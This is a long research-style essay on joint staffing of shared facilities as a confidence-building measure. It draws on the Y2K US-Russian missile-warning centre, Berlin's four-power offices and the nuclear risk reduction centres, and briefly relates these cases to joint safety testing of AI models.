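# Joint staffing of shared facilities as a confidence-building measure in arms control and AI

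## What joint staffing is and how it could build confidence

In joint staffing, rival parties assign their own people to work on a shared task at the same site, under rules that both have agreed. On New Year's Eve 1999, for example, American and Russian officers watched for missile launches together at a centre on Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, in case a computer that could not handle the change of date reported an attack that was not happening. Begley's *How We Rang in 2000* describes three Russians picking up their hot lines to Moscow as midnight approached there. Nothing went wrong, and the officers shook hands. The next day John Hamre, the US deputy secretary of defense, told reporters that the centre had been "an act of reassurance between us and Russia", according to the Department of Defense's *Year 2000 Rollover Update* (2000).

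Rivals have tried related arrangements since 1945, in occupied Berlin, at missile factories and nuclear plants, and along ceasefire lines. In an AI counterpart of the Colorado room, staff from competing companies or states would test a model's safety together. Governments have made little progress on the idea. Puscas (2024) found in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that states often called for such measures but had held no advanced multilateral talks on what they would look like. In the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), the board suggested information-sharing and common testing standards as possible measures for military AI.

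### Confidence-building, verification and managed access

A confidence-building measure is a step rivals take to make their conduct easier to understand, without necessarily limiting their weapons or technology. The UN's disarmament office uses the term more broadly, and its catalogue, UNODA's *Military CBMs*, also includes limits on troops and exercises. Such measures are voluntary, and states can adopt them without having equal forces or agreeing on the threat. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in 1963 is an early example. According to Puscas, the term entered diplomacy after 35 states agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to tell one another about major military activities and, if they chose, to invite observers. Spurgeon Keeny, then president of the Arms Control Association, applied the term to the Colorado centre before it opened, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia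 to Jointly Staff Missile Center*.

Confidence in this sense is less than trust. The UN's advisory board separates measures that build trust, which often need sustained political investment, from measures that build confidence, which can work where trust is low. The Colorado centre fits the second description. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* relates that Russia broke off the talks that led to the centre in the spring of 1999, in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Russian officers still came to Colorado that December.

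Verification has the narrower purpose of gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping a specific commitment. In the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a panel of government experts gave it the tasks of detecting violations early enough for other parties to respond, deterring would-be violators and building confidence. The officers in Colorado were not doing verification, because neither country had made a commitment for them to check. Inspecting a chemical plant under a treaty that bans chemical weapons is verification, and it may also build confidence.

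Inspections of that kind usually depend on managed access, a set of rules that let the inspected party, or host, protect its secrets while the inspectors still answer the agreed question. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out these rules for challenge inspections, which one member state can request at a site where it suspects another of a violation. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may have the inspectors choose a sample of buildings to enter instead of entering them all, and it may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has shielded is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

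Governments always have sources of information besides people on site. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on "national technical means": satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. Some proposals for AI keep this outside monitoring even when they add a shared inspectorate. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each continue to run its own verification effort, built on its intelligence services, alongside the treaty's technical body. The value of a joint team therefore depends on what it adds to outside monitoring, and it adds little about undeclared sites.

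### Forms of presence

In the most mixed form, people from both parties work the same shift on the same task as one crew. Each crew in Colorado consisted of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). The staffing was fully joint, but the host still had an advantage because all the electronic warning data came from the American side.

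In cross-inspection, each party's nationals inspect the other party's sites. Argentina and Brazil do this at their nuclear plants through a common agency. Cross-inspection counts as joint staffing only when inspectors of both nationalities work for one body under one set of rules, as they do in that agency, rather than for separate inspectorates that trade visits.

Resident inspectors stay for long periods at a site that belongs to the other party, as American inspectors did at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Residency is a close comparison to joint staffing because it shows how rivals get along day after day under strict rules. It is not joint staffing proper, because the inspectors share the site with their hosts but are there to check on them. Liaison officers share even less, since they work in or near the other party's headquarters to pass messages and answer questions but do not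 help run anything.

The arrangement furthest from joint staffing is a neutral third party, which keeps the rivals apart. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from a challenge inspection team, although the accuser may name an observer. Neutral teams are a useful comparison because they show what rivals can achieve without working together.

A more integrated team does not necessarily learn more. For example, a resident inspector with the right to look inside a container may learn more than a member of an integrated crew who watches a screen that the host controls.

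### Four ways it might work

Joint staffing could reassure a rival in four ways, and they call for different evidence.

Joint staffing may supply information that satellites and spies miss, leading the visiting staff's government to revise its estimate. The best evidence of this would be a dated change in that estimate, or in a policy based on it, that could be traced to what the team learned. Linton Brooks, a former US arms negotiator, gives an example in Acton's *Beyond Treaties* (2012). In 1989 the United States proposed a series of joint experiments with the Soviet Union. These came to include visits to submarine tunnels, which eased American concerns about the tunnels. This is the right kind of evidence, though a practitioner's summary is weaker than a before-and-after record would be.

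Granting access may also signal good intent, because a host that admits a rival's officers gives up some secrets, and a host planning a violation would usually have more to lose. The Stimson Center's *2000 Russian Ministry of Defense Visit* (2020), about a Russian delegation's tour of an American nuclear missile base, argues that on-the-ground access can demonstrate intent. The signal works only if honest hosts accept access more readily than cheats do. If so, the rival's suspicion should fall as soon as the host agrees to let the team in, before the team has reported anything.

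Refusals are harder to interpret. Russia dropped an earlier proposal to receive American officers in Moscow, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000) reported, and it kept its electronic warning data out of the Colorado centre. Some analysts thought Russia was hiding how far its warning system had decayed. When a host refuses in order to hide weakness, the refusal is little evidence of whether it means harm.

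Third, people in the same room may clear up a misunderstanding faster than diplomats can. According to the newspaper, American and Russian leaders would have had 6 to 10 minutes to decide whether to retaliate against an apparent attack. Good evidence that joint staffing helps here would be a log of real incidents, showing what alarmed one side, how long the explanation took and whether it changed what commanders did. There is no such log from the Colorado centre. Pete Verga, a Pentagon official, said at the New Year's Day briefing that the centre had not had to process any incidents that met its criteria. Steinbruner gives a reason to be cautious about judging such a centre by quiet periods. He expected a permanent centre to be modestly helpful in normal times, but thought a serious problem of reassurance would arise only in a confrontation between the two countries, when the danger of a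 false alarm would be much higher.

Finally, the work may change how the people involved see each other. Both sides reportedly got along very well during the weeks in Colorado. This is weak evidence, since officers picked by their own services for such a posting may have been well disposed from the start. A better test would measure attitudes before and after, compare the participants with similar officers who stayed at home, and check whether any goodwill extended beyond immediate colleagues to the other side as a whole. Researchers have run similar experiments on contact between hostile groups. Even a lasting change in a few officers' attitudes would matter little to their governments unless it influenced decision-makers.

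### The conflict between reassurance and secrecy

The access that reassures a guest also exposes the host's secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes monitoring can't do both. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that wants to prove it has not deployed a certain weapon at its bases. The state has to reveal where the bases are, which would help a future enemy target them.

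Companies face a commercial version of the problem. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. An AI developer has at least as much to protect. Testers with deep access to a model might learn how the developer built it or be able to copy its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and adds that the parallel with nuclear weapons is limited. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the competitors may have no comparable reason for restraint.

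Steinbruner analyzed the same conflict for missile warning. He argued that reassurance would be strongest if both countries shared all their sensor data as it came in and interpreted it with the same algorithms at the same time. Each restriction, filter or delay leaves more room for suspicion, though he thought nobody could measure definitively how much.

### How much a clean report is worth

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why filters matter. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the host is violating an agreement. A visiting joint team gives a compliant host a clean report 95% of the time and raises a false alarm the other 5%. It gives a violating host a clean report 20% of the time.

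Picture 1,000 such hosts. Of the 900 that comply, 855 get a clean report. Of the 100 violators, 20 do. That makes 875 clean reports, of which 20 belong to violators, so a clean report cuts the rival's suspicion from 10% to about 2.3%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.020 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

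Now suppose the host filters what the team sees, so that a violator would get a clean report 90% of the time. Nothing else changes:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.090 ÷ 0.945 ≈ 9.5%

After the team's visit and clean report, the rival is almost exactly as suspicious as before, because a clean report lowers suspicion only to the extent that violators pass less often than honest hosts. More visits would help little. Even if each visit were an independent test, it would take 29 clean reports under the filter to lower suspicion as much as one clean report without it. In practice the visits would not be independent, because the same filter would tend to hide the same thing each time.

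A violator will also try to improve its odds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks in an AI agreement, so a 20% pass rate could rise over the years. If the rival does not notice, it will still believe the 2.3% figure when the true figure is closer to 9.5%, and such false reassurance may be worse than no reassurance.

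Filtering can even leave suspicion higher than it was at the start, as Steinbruner feared. The calculations above assume that the rival treats the filter as a fixed condition of the visit. Suppose instead that every violator would insist on a filter but only half of honest hosts would. The demand alone then raises suspicion from 10% to about 18%, and a clean report lowers it only to about 17%.

Filters differ, though, in what they hide. When a chemical plant limits sample analysis to whether banned substances are present, its commercial recipes stay secret, but inspectors can still catch a plant making nerve agent. Information barriers are meant to do the same for nuclear warheads by showing inspectors only an agreed result, such as yes or no.

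## Four-power offices in Berlin, 1945–1990

The powers that defeated Germany shared offices in Berlin because they expected to run the country together for a short time. In November 1944 American, British, French and Soviet representatives agreed to divide Germany into occupation zones. They later split Berlin, which lay about 100 miles inside the Soviet zone, into four sectors. They did not put a Western right to travel to the city in writing. Harrington's *The Air Force Can Deliver Anything*, an official US Air Force history, explains that the planners expected armies to move freely between zones until a peace conference reached a settlement. In May 1945 General Lucius Clay, later the American military governor, said of four-power cooperation, "It's got to work."

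The Allied Kommandatura governed Berlin, the Berlin Air Safety Centre kept track of aircraft, and Spandau Prison held Nazi war criminals. Soviet officers left the Kommandatura in 1948, but they kept working in the prison until 1987 and in the air centre until the end of 1990.

### The Kommandatura

The Kommandatura, a committee of senior officers from the four armies, met two or three times a week, according to The Past's *Berlin, year zero*. According to Walled-In-Berlin's *Allied Kommandatura governs Berlin*, an American colonel, Frank Howley, had the job of planning how to run the city when the four could not agree, but Washington then insisted on unanimity in every case. This gave each power a veto over the city's government.

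By the end of 1947 the powers were deadlocked over Germany's future, and the Western governments decided to build a separate state in their own zones, where the Soviets could not block them. In March 1948 Soviet delegates walked out of the Allied Control Council, which governed Germany as a whole, and on 16 June they left the Kommandatura. Eight days later the Soviets cut road, rail and barge traffic to the Western sectors, and kept up the blockade until May 1949.

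The three Western commandants resumed work in December 1948 without the Soviets, who never returned. Robert Murphy, the US political adviser for Germany, reported to Washington by telegram that the commandants had declared at their meeting that the Soviets could return whenever they chose to abide by the four-power agreements. The commandants tightened these terms in May 1949, when they made clear that a returning Soviet delegation would have no veto over the city government, as the CBS correspondent Bill Downs reported at the time in *1949. Western Occupation Powers Grant Greater Autonomy to West Berlin*.

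### How a flight notice crossed the room

The Control Council approved the air centre on 30 November 1945, along with three corridors, each 20 miles wide, linking Berlin to Hamburg, Hanover and Frankfurt. The centre opened in February 1946. It also covered the Berlin Control Zone, the airspace within 20 miles of the building. Officers from all four powers staffed it day and night.

The Western powers needed the centre more than the Soviets did. An American telegram of April 1946 in the U.S. State Department files describes the balance of corridor flights as "completely one-sided in our favor" and adds that American air officials continually had to press the Soviets for arrangements that mainly served the West.

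The American desk handled flight notices for the Frankfurt corridor, the French desk for Hanover and the British desk for Hamburg. The officer receiving a notice passed the flight's details to the Soviet desk, where the controller consulted Soviet air defence. According to the aviation group OPSGROUP, a request could receive one of three answers: permission with the flight's safety guaranteed, permission without that guarantee, or refusal. A separate air traffic control centre guided the planes.

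A refusal mattered mainly to aircraft from other countries, which, unlike American, British and French planes, needed permission to use the corridors. Harrington writes that the 1945 agreement let the three Western powers' planes fly without giving the Soviets advance notice, and any change to the rules required the consent of all four powers. The Soviet controller's main means of pressure on their planes was therefore to refuse to guarantee their safety. In one case, recorded in a British file in the History Commons collection, Soviet officials alleged that a cargo plane had dropped propaganda leaflets on an East German village, and said they could not guarantee the plane's safety until there had been an investigation. The pilot denied dropping anything, and the British thought the leaflets had come from a passing balloon.

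The rules set no maximum height for the corridors, but the Soviets claimed a ceiling of 10,000 feet. Time's *Ceiling Unlimited* describes an American officer filing a plan for a transport plane to come in at 25,000 feet. The Soviet representative protested at once, and the American shrugged. After 1960 Western planes rarely flew above the ceiling, though their governments never accepted it.

### The blockade and the corridor crises

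On 5 April 1948, before the full blockade, a Soviet fighter harassing a British airliner collided with it over Berlin, killing everyone on both aircraft. A month later the Soviet representative at the centre tried to ban night flying. The Western representatives replied that no single power could impose restrictions. Once the blockade began, British and American aircraft supplied the city in more than 278,000 flights. The U.S. Air Force counts 173 incidents in which Soviet planes buzzed transports or flew too close, and 123 in which transports came under fire.

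The Soviets kept their seat at the centre throughout, but the centre should not be credited with keeping the air corridors open. Harrington argues that they stayed open because the Soviets would have had to use force first to close them. The Soviets could close a road and leave the West to decide whether to fight its way through, but to stop an aircraft they had to attack it and risk war with the only country that had atomic weapons. He doubts that the written air agreement made the difference, since the Soviets ignored written agreements on surface traffic.

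Attacks on aircraft continued after the blockade. In 1952 two Soviet fighters badly damaged an Air France airliner in an air corridor, and its pilot landed in Berlin with two engines shut down. The Soviets later shot down a British Lincoln bomber, which led to talks on where the corridor boundaries lay. The air centre outlasted these incidents, but later joint centres in Donbas, Kaesong and Istanbul failed when one party withdrew or, at Kaesong, blew up the building.

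In February 1962 the Soviets tried to use the centre to take over airspace. They asked to reserve the Frankfurt corridor up to 7,000 feet for more than three hours, and the other two up to 7,500 feet for four hours, according to The Press' *Soviet "Booking" Of Air Space Defied* (1962). The Western controllers immediately replied that the four-power rules did not allow such bookings and that every flight, including Soviet ones, had to go through the centre individually. Western governments then sent airliners through the reserved space with military crews and no passengers.

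Walter Dowling, the American ambassador in Bonn, feared that the Soviets were building a public case that the centre could no longer keep flights safe. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*, he warned that they could then argue for dismantling the centre and giving East Germany control of the flights. He wanted to send regular passenger services through the reserved airspace, with fighters ready to protect them, but admitted that the British and French would not agree. The Soviets did not hand over control, and the centre kept operating.

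The best-documented dispute began in February 1984, when the Soviet controller announced that all future low-level reservations would run the full length of the corridors. The Soviets had already been reserving parts of the corridors for several years, and the four powers had avoided the legal problem by treating these reservations as "requests" instead of "demands". According to the CIA's *Challenges to the Western Position In and Around Berlin* (1985), airliners that needed to be able to enter the control zone at 2,500 feet often had to enter at 5,500 feet or higher, then descend steeply or circle. Western governments protested but kept their planes out of the reserved space.

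For most of the year, Soviet officers at the centre said they had no authority to decide anything and could only pass messages to their superiors. In December they began leaving some airspace free near Berlin. This compromise was informal and did not end the danger. A CIA report that month described Soviet helicopters trying to force down an American army plane inside the control zone.

U.S. Command, Berlin's *Berlin Command Consolidated Historical Review, 1985-86* (1989) records how the compromise developed. The Soviets left 10.5 miles free outside the control zone, plus 3.7 miles for every 1,000 feet a reservation rose above 3,500 feet. That extra distance allows a descent of about three degrees, close to an airliner's normal landing slope. The Soviets seem to have accepted much of the Western safety argument in practice, but when asked to accept the West's guidelines formally, they did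 not reply until January 1987, and then refused.

### Why the air centre outlived the Kommandatura

The air centre's narrow task helped, mainly because disagreement did not halt its work. The Soviet controller could protest against a flight, but the plane would usually still take off. In the Kommandatura, a veto could stop a decision about how to run the city.

Spandau Prison was staffed in a similar way. Each power supplied a governor and a set of wardens, and the four armies took monthly turns guarding the outside. Marten van Heuven, a legal adviser at the American mission in the 1960s, recalls in an oral history from ADST, which interviews former diplomats, that the Americans always had December. If the powers could not agree on a change, the prisoners stayed where they were. After 1966 the only prisoner was Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Spandau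 prison, Rudolph Hess leads a Spartan life* reported in 1985 that an officer and 37 soldiers were guarding him in a prison of 600 cells, which cost West German taxpayers $670,000 a year. The arrangement ended when he died in August 1987.

The danger of collisions gave both sides a further reason to keep the air centre. Time's *The Troubled Sky* reported that in 1961 many Western officers expected the Soviets to walk out one day, leaving Western planes to fly unannounced among Communist aircraft. Yet Spandau also survived, without any comparable danger. The two sides also saw the risk differently. In 1984 Soviet officials told the Americans that any Soviet pilot could fly a Western plane safely under the new restrictions.

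Legal rights probably explain more. The Western powers based their presence in Berlin on the claim that all four victors were still responsible for the city, and every flight notice a Soviet officer handled supported that claim. Time similarly wrote that the centre tied the Soviets to "tacit recognition" of the West's right to fly. In the CIA's judgement, the four-power role also benefited the Soviets by marking them as victors of the Second World War and giving them some leverage over the East German government. The Kommandatura offered similar symbolic benefits, but staying in it meant letting rivals block decisions about how to govern. Three institutions are too few to separate these causes with much confidence.

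### The liaison missions

Under an agreement of April 1947, the American and Soviet commands in Germany each accepted a small military liaison mission from the other side. Britain and France had similar arrangements with the Soviets. The teams drove around the host's zone, officially to keep the two commands in touch, and increasingly to collect intelligence. Unlike the staff of the four-power offices, they did not share an office or a task with their hosts. Thompson's *Getting Clobbered* describes them as overt intelligence units that could generally travel freely outside restricted areas.

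The military liaison missions could learn things that flight notices did not reveal. American teams watched for signs that Soviet forces were preparing to attack, and their findings fed into all high-level discussions of the Soviet threat, according to the U.S. Army's *US Military Liaison Mission Ends October 3 1990*. The missions may therefore have provided more reassurance than the air centre, although they were much less integrated. However, the Army's account of its own unit is weak evidence for this because it does not identify any estimate that the findings changed.

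The work was also dangerous. On 24 March 1985 Major Arthur Nicholson and his driver, Staff Sergeant Jessie Schatz, went to observe a Soviet tank training area near Ludwigslust. *Major Arthur D. Nicholson, Jr. Becomes Last Cold War Casualty* (Quinn, 2013) reports that they were unarmed, in uniform and in a marked vehicle. A Soviet sentry shot Nicholson, and about an hour passed before the Soviets gave him medical help. He died at the scene. In their first statements, the Soviets blamed him for spying on prohibited ground.

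The State Department advised against expelling Soviet liaison officers, because a round of expulsions could have reduced the American and other Western missions as well. The two commanders met on 12 April and started negotiations on safety. A year later, their staffs signed an agreement that shrank the restricted areas, opened the roads along their edges and required the Soviets to issue soldiers cards with instructions never to use force against mission members. U.S. Command, Berlin, counted two serious incidents after the killing. In July 1985, during the talks, Soviet soldiers rammed a vehicle carrying the head of the American mission. In September 1987, five soldiers fired on another vehicle and slightly wounded the driver, and this time the Soviets apologised.

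### Did the air centre build trust?

The CIA's 1985 assessment suggests that nearly forty years in the same room had not led American officials to interpret Soviet behaviour more generously. Shared information made them more suspicious. The centre's records showed 76 Soviet airspace reservations from 20 February to 16 October 1984, against 75 in the same period of 1983. When American officials compared the reservations with actual Soviet flying, they found that the Soviets often left the reserved airspace empty. They concluded, perhaps correctly, that the Soviets had deliberately inconvenienced Western traffic for a small gain in military flexibility.

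Officers at the centre formed personal relationships. According to the CIA, these sometimes made it harder to tell whether a Soviet officer was following instructions or acting on that day's mood. For example, the Americans suspected that a Soviet statement about East German control over small Western airlines was not made on instructions, because nobody repeated it at later meetings.

There is better evidence that the centre reduced the risk of accidents. Advance notice of reservations gave air traffic controllers time to reroute planes, and the CIA attributed the lack of serious safety incidents in 1984 largely to such adjustments and to good weather. But advance notice could not stop a pilot from deliberately flying too close, as the 1948 collision had shown. It is also impossible to count the accidents the centre prevented.

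Sharing a room could help even when one side was making threats. On 7 April 1984 the Soviet controller demanded the name of the company that owned a small corporate jet. Western controllers normally withheld this because they gave the Soviets only the information flight safety required. The Soviet controller warned that Soviet forces might otherwise treat the plane as a combat aircraft. Fighters were already circling in the corridor, and the American officer gave way. Having both officers in one room may have prevented an attack on the jet, but it also let the Soviets extract a concession. Afterwards the Western powers let the Soviets inspect books listing the owners of all aircraft.

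By October 1986 the three Western missions in Berlin credited the Soviets with a "generally positive record of compliance" with the West's proposed rules for reservations. Confidence had grown because Soviet conduct had become easier to predict. This improvement probably came more from diplomacy elsewhere than from working relationships at the centre. The CIA had expected a settlement to depend on better relations between the governments, and the first Soviet concession came a few weeks before the American and Soviet foreign ministers met in January 1985.

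## Missile-warning centres shared by the United States and Russia

A Soviet controller in Berlin who was unsure about an aircraft had time to telephone his superiors and argue with the American across the room. Missiles leave far less time. The Russian arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig estimated in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) that a missile from an American submarine near Russia could hit Moscow in about 15 minutes, and that Russia's satellites and radars might not both confirm the attack until about 10 minutes before impact.

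From 1983, American senators and officials repeatedly proposed that officers from both countries sort out false alarms together. Their efforts led to two national offices joined by a data link, a joint room in Colorado that ran for less than four weeks, and an agreement on a permanent centre in Moscow that never opened.

### From mixed crews to national offices

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson introduced a measure requiring the Pentagon to study ways to reduce the risk of nuclear confrontation. In its April 1983 reply, the Pentagon backed better communications, including a hotline that could carry documents, but considered a joint US-Soviet crisis centre premature. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) records the objections. Soviet staff might spy or spread false information. A centre would add a layer to decision-making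 when speed mattered most. It would also give Moscow a standing claim to discuss any crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse.

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group, whose members included James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser. In November 1983 the group called for a nuclear risk reduction centre in each capital, staffed day and night. Each side would post liaison officers to the other's centre as a first step towards joint crews. The centres would plan for nuclear threats from terrorists or third countries, explain military activity that might look alarming in a crisis, and discuss nuclear doctrine.

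William Perry, a member of the group, had already described a version with joint crews in both Washington and Moscow, according to CISAC's *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, a record of meetings at Stanford University. Perry had experienced a false warning of a large Soviet attack, caused by a computer fault at the American warning headquarters.

By 1986 two other members, Blechman and Krepon, were recommending separate national staffs. They argued in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1986) that neither government had an institution whose only job was to reduce nuclear risks, so more immediate business kept pushing the subject aside. A national centre would give the job to full-time specialists, who would train as a team and give their own leaders technical advice in a crisis. A mixed crew could hardly have given such advice, because the Americans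 would have been advising their president in front of Soviet officers.

From day to day, the centres would exchange the notices that arms agreements required, which needed only a good data link. Officers from the other side's embassy could visit under escort. Blechman and Krepon would have left political disputes to diplomats and the hotline. They accepted that the centres might give the Soviets new chances to spy or mislead, but thought these risks were inherent in US-Soviet relations and that professional staff could manage them.

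Both sides were suspicious of even this cautious version. The Pentagon feared it would give the Soviets a new way to spy, and Kremlin officials feared that a centre in Moscow would expose Soviet secrets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treaty Is Ready--but Centers on Risk Reduction Are Not*. American agencies argued for months over which of them should house the Washington centre. The Pentagon resisted because it would have had to admit Soviet officials, and the State Department eventually hosted it.

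The two governments signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. Each would staff its own centre, and the plan for mixed crews was reduced to access for liaison officers. The centres' scope was also narrower than the senators had planned, and some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of narrowing it on purpose. But *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports suggesting that the American delegation had proposed several wider roles and the Soviets had insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

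### The risk reduction centres since 1987

The centres became a secure channel for arms-control messages. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. By 2023 it handled notices under 13 treaties and agreements and had links to more than 50 other countries and organisations. Staff translate each incoming message and pass it to the agencies concerned, and an operator tests the line to Russia every two hours.

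Message counts show that the line works, but not that it has made war less likely, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge. Their best example is from 11 September 2001. The United States had put its forces on high alert after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". One side was explaining an alarming move while it was happening, which the Colorado centre never had occasion to do. But nobody has shown that Russian commanders would otherwise have misread the alert. Relations were good enough that day for Vladimir Putin to be the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush and offer help.

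Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 barely affected the number of notices the two countries exchanged. That year the American centre sent 1,182 notices under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891, both close to the 2017 figures. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States kept sending notices until June, hoping Russia would resume.

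New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). In 2022 the treaty had accounted for about two-fifths of all the American centre's messages, including those to and from other countries. The line stayed in use after the treaty was suspended. In 2023 the centre's director, Jody Daniel, confirmed that operators were still exchanging test messages several times a day, and both governments had promised to keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) calls that agreement a model of how technical measures can survive extreme political tension.

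The centres have therefore lasted far longer than any joint crew. Each government uses only its own staff and keeps its own secrets, which would also be an attraction of the proposed US-China notification system for AI incidents. The weakness is that each side learns only what the other chooses to send.

### The New Year's room in Colorado

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin revived the idea of a joint crew in September 1998, when they agreed in Moscow to share information on missile launches. A permanent centre could not be ready before the end of 1999, and American officials worried about how Russian warning computers would handle the change of date to 2000, so they proposed a temporary centre in Colorado. In February 1999 a senior Pentagon official said that Russia might supply its own warning data to the centre, but that the project could go ahead without it, as Garamone (1999) reported in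 *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*.

Russia suspended the talks that spring because of Kosovo and declined to supply the data when the talks resumed. Kozaryn (1999) reports in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* that the two defence ministers signed the agreement on 13 September.

Eighteen Russian officers worked at the centre from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, by Steinbruner's count. The $4.5 million site was on the second floor of an office building just inside the gates of Peterson Air Force Base, near but separate from the main American warning centre under Cheyenne Mountain. Each mixed crew of eight had clusters of desks with computers, a large video display and a red telephone with a secure line to Russia.

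When American sensors detected a launch, Cheyenne Mountain would process the signals and pass on seven facts:

- the time of launch
- the starting point
- the direction of flight
- the expected time of impact
- the expected place of impact
- the type of rocket
- whether there was one missile or several

The officers would discuss what they saw, and the Russians would report to Moscow. If the alarm began in Russia, officers there could telephone the room to ask what the American screens showed and describe their own readings. Lieutenant Colonel David Hale, who commanded the first shift, told the Los Angeles Times that the room was "a fusion center between Moscow and Cheyenne Mountain". That overstated the exchange, since all the electronic data came from the American side.

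The only launches that news reports connect with the centre were Russian Scud missiles fired at Chechnya before midnight on New Year's Eve. The newspaper credited the joint crews with detecting three. Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999) mentions one missile and credits American satellites, which the military had upgraded after the Gulf War to spot short-range launches. The accounts are compatible, because the crews depended on those satellites. But the centre's rules covered only launches of 500 kilometres or more, so the Scuds were outside its remit.

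The Scud launches were a poor test of the centre, because Russia knew it had fired them and nobody mistook them for an attack on the United States. The weeks in Colorado did show that the two militaries could agree on procedures, share a watch and keep a line to Moscow open. The crews also tried out an early version of a secure website on which each country could announce its rocket launches in advance. American officers expected to carry much of this over to the permanent centre.

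### The agreement on a centre in Moscow

Clinton and Putin signed the agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center on 4 June 2000. Its text, the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2000), is detailed enough to specify the language of the signs, which were to be in Russian on the outside and in Russian and English inside.

Each country would appoint a head, and the two heads would run the centre together with equal rights. Six crews would each have two Americans and two Russians. The whole staff would include far more Russians (81) than Americans (16), because Russia would provide 50 security staff as well as the cooks, cleaners and electricians. Both heads would manage these support workers.

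A Joint Commission of more senior defence officials would oversee the heads and meet at least twice a year. It could act only by agreement, and if it was deadlocked for 30 days, the question would go to the two governments. Once the centre was running, a deadlock in the commission would not necessarily have stopped the daily exchange of data, much as a Soviet protest in the Berlin air centre did not usually stop a flight. Before the centre opened, however, either government could hold up the project.

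Both countries would supply data, which Russia had not agreed to do in Colorado. The reports would contain much the same facts as before and would arrive in "near real time, if possible". Each side would process its data before sharing it and would not reveal which satellite or radar had produced it.

The exchange would grow in three phases. At first the two countries would report launches of their own long-range missiles and, with rare exceptions, their own space rockets. In the second phase they would add their other ballistic missiles that could fly more than 1,500 kilometres or climb above 500 kilometres. In the third they would add other countries' missiles heading over or towards either of them, and any foreign launch that might confuse the other side's warning system. The agreement set no dates for the phases, and the Joint Commission would decide when to move to the next one.

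It also left taxes and liability unsettled. The countries would split the costs equally, but they would decide later how to handle taxes and customs duties, in a way that was consistent with equal funding and took account of both countries' laws. They also had to agree on who would pay for any damage from the project, and construction could not go beyond design work until those liability agreements came into force. The centre was meant to start operating one year after the signing.

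### Why it never opened

The building was still empty when that date passed. Fox News reported in 2001 that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. Both sides could cite the agreement in their favour. It divided costs equally, which an American tax payment to Moscow would have upset, but it also placed the centre on Russian soil, where Russian tax law applied. American officials also feared setting a precedent that would cause trouble elsewhere. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the two governments settled these matters within two months.

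The United States and Russia did not settle these issues. The George W. Bush administration took office in January 2001 and put the project under review, along with much else it had inherited. According to Steinbruner, when Bush and Putin first met that June, the site of the future centre was an overgrown lot where local teenagers reportedly went to drink.

Taxes and liability are a weak explanation by themselves. The Colorado project survived a suspension over a war and then opened about three months after the ministers signed. It had an immovable deadline and used an American office building. The Moscow centre had no such deadline and needed building work in Russia, so each government could wait for the other to give way.

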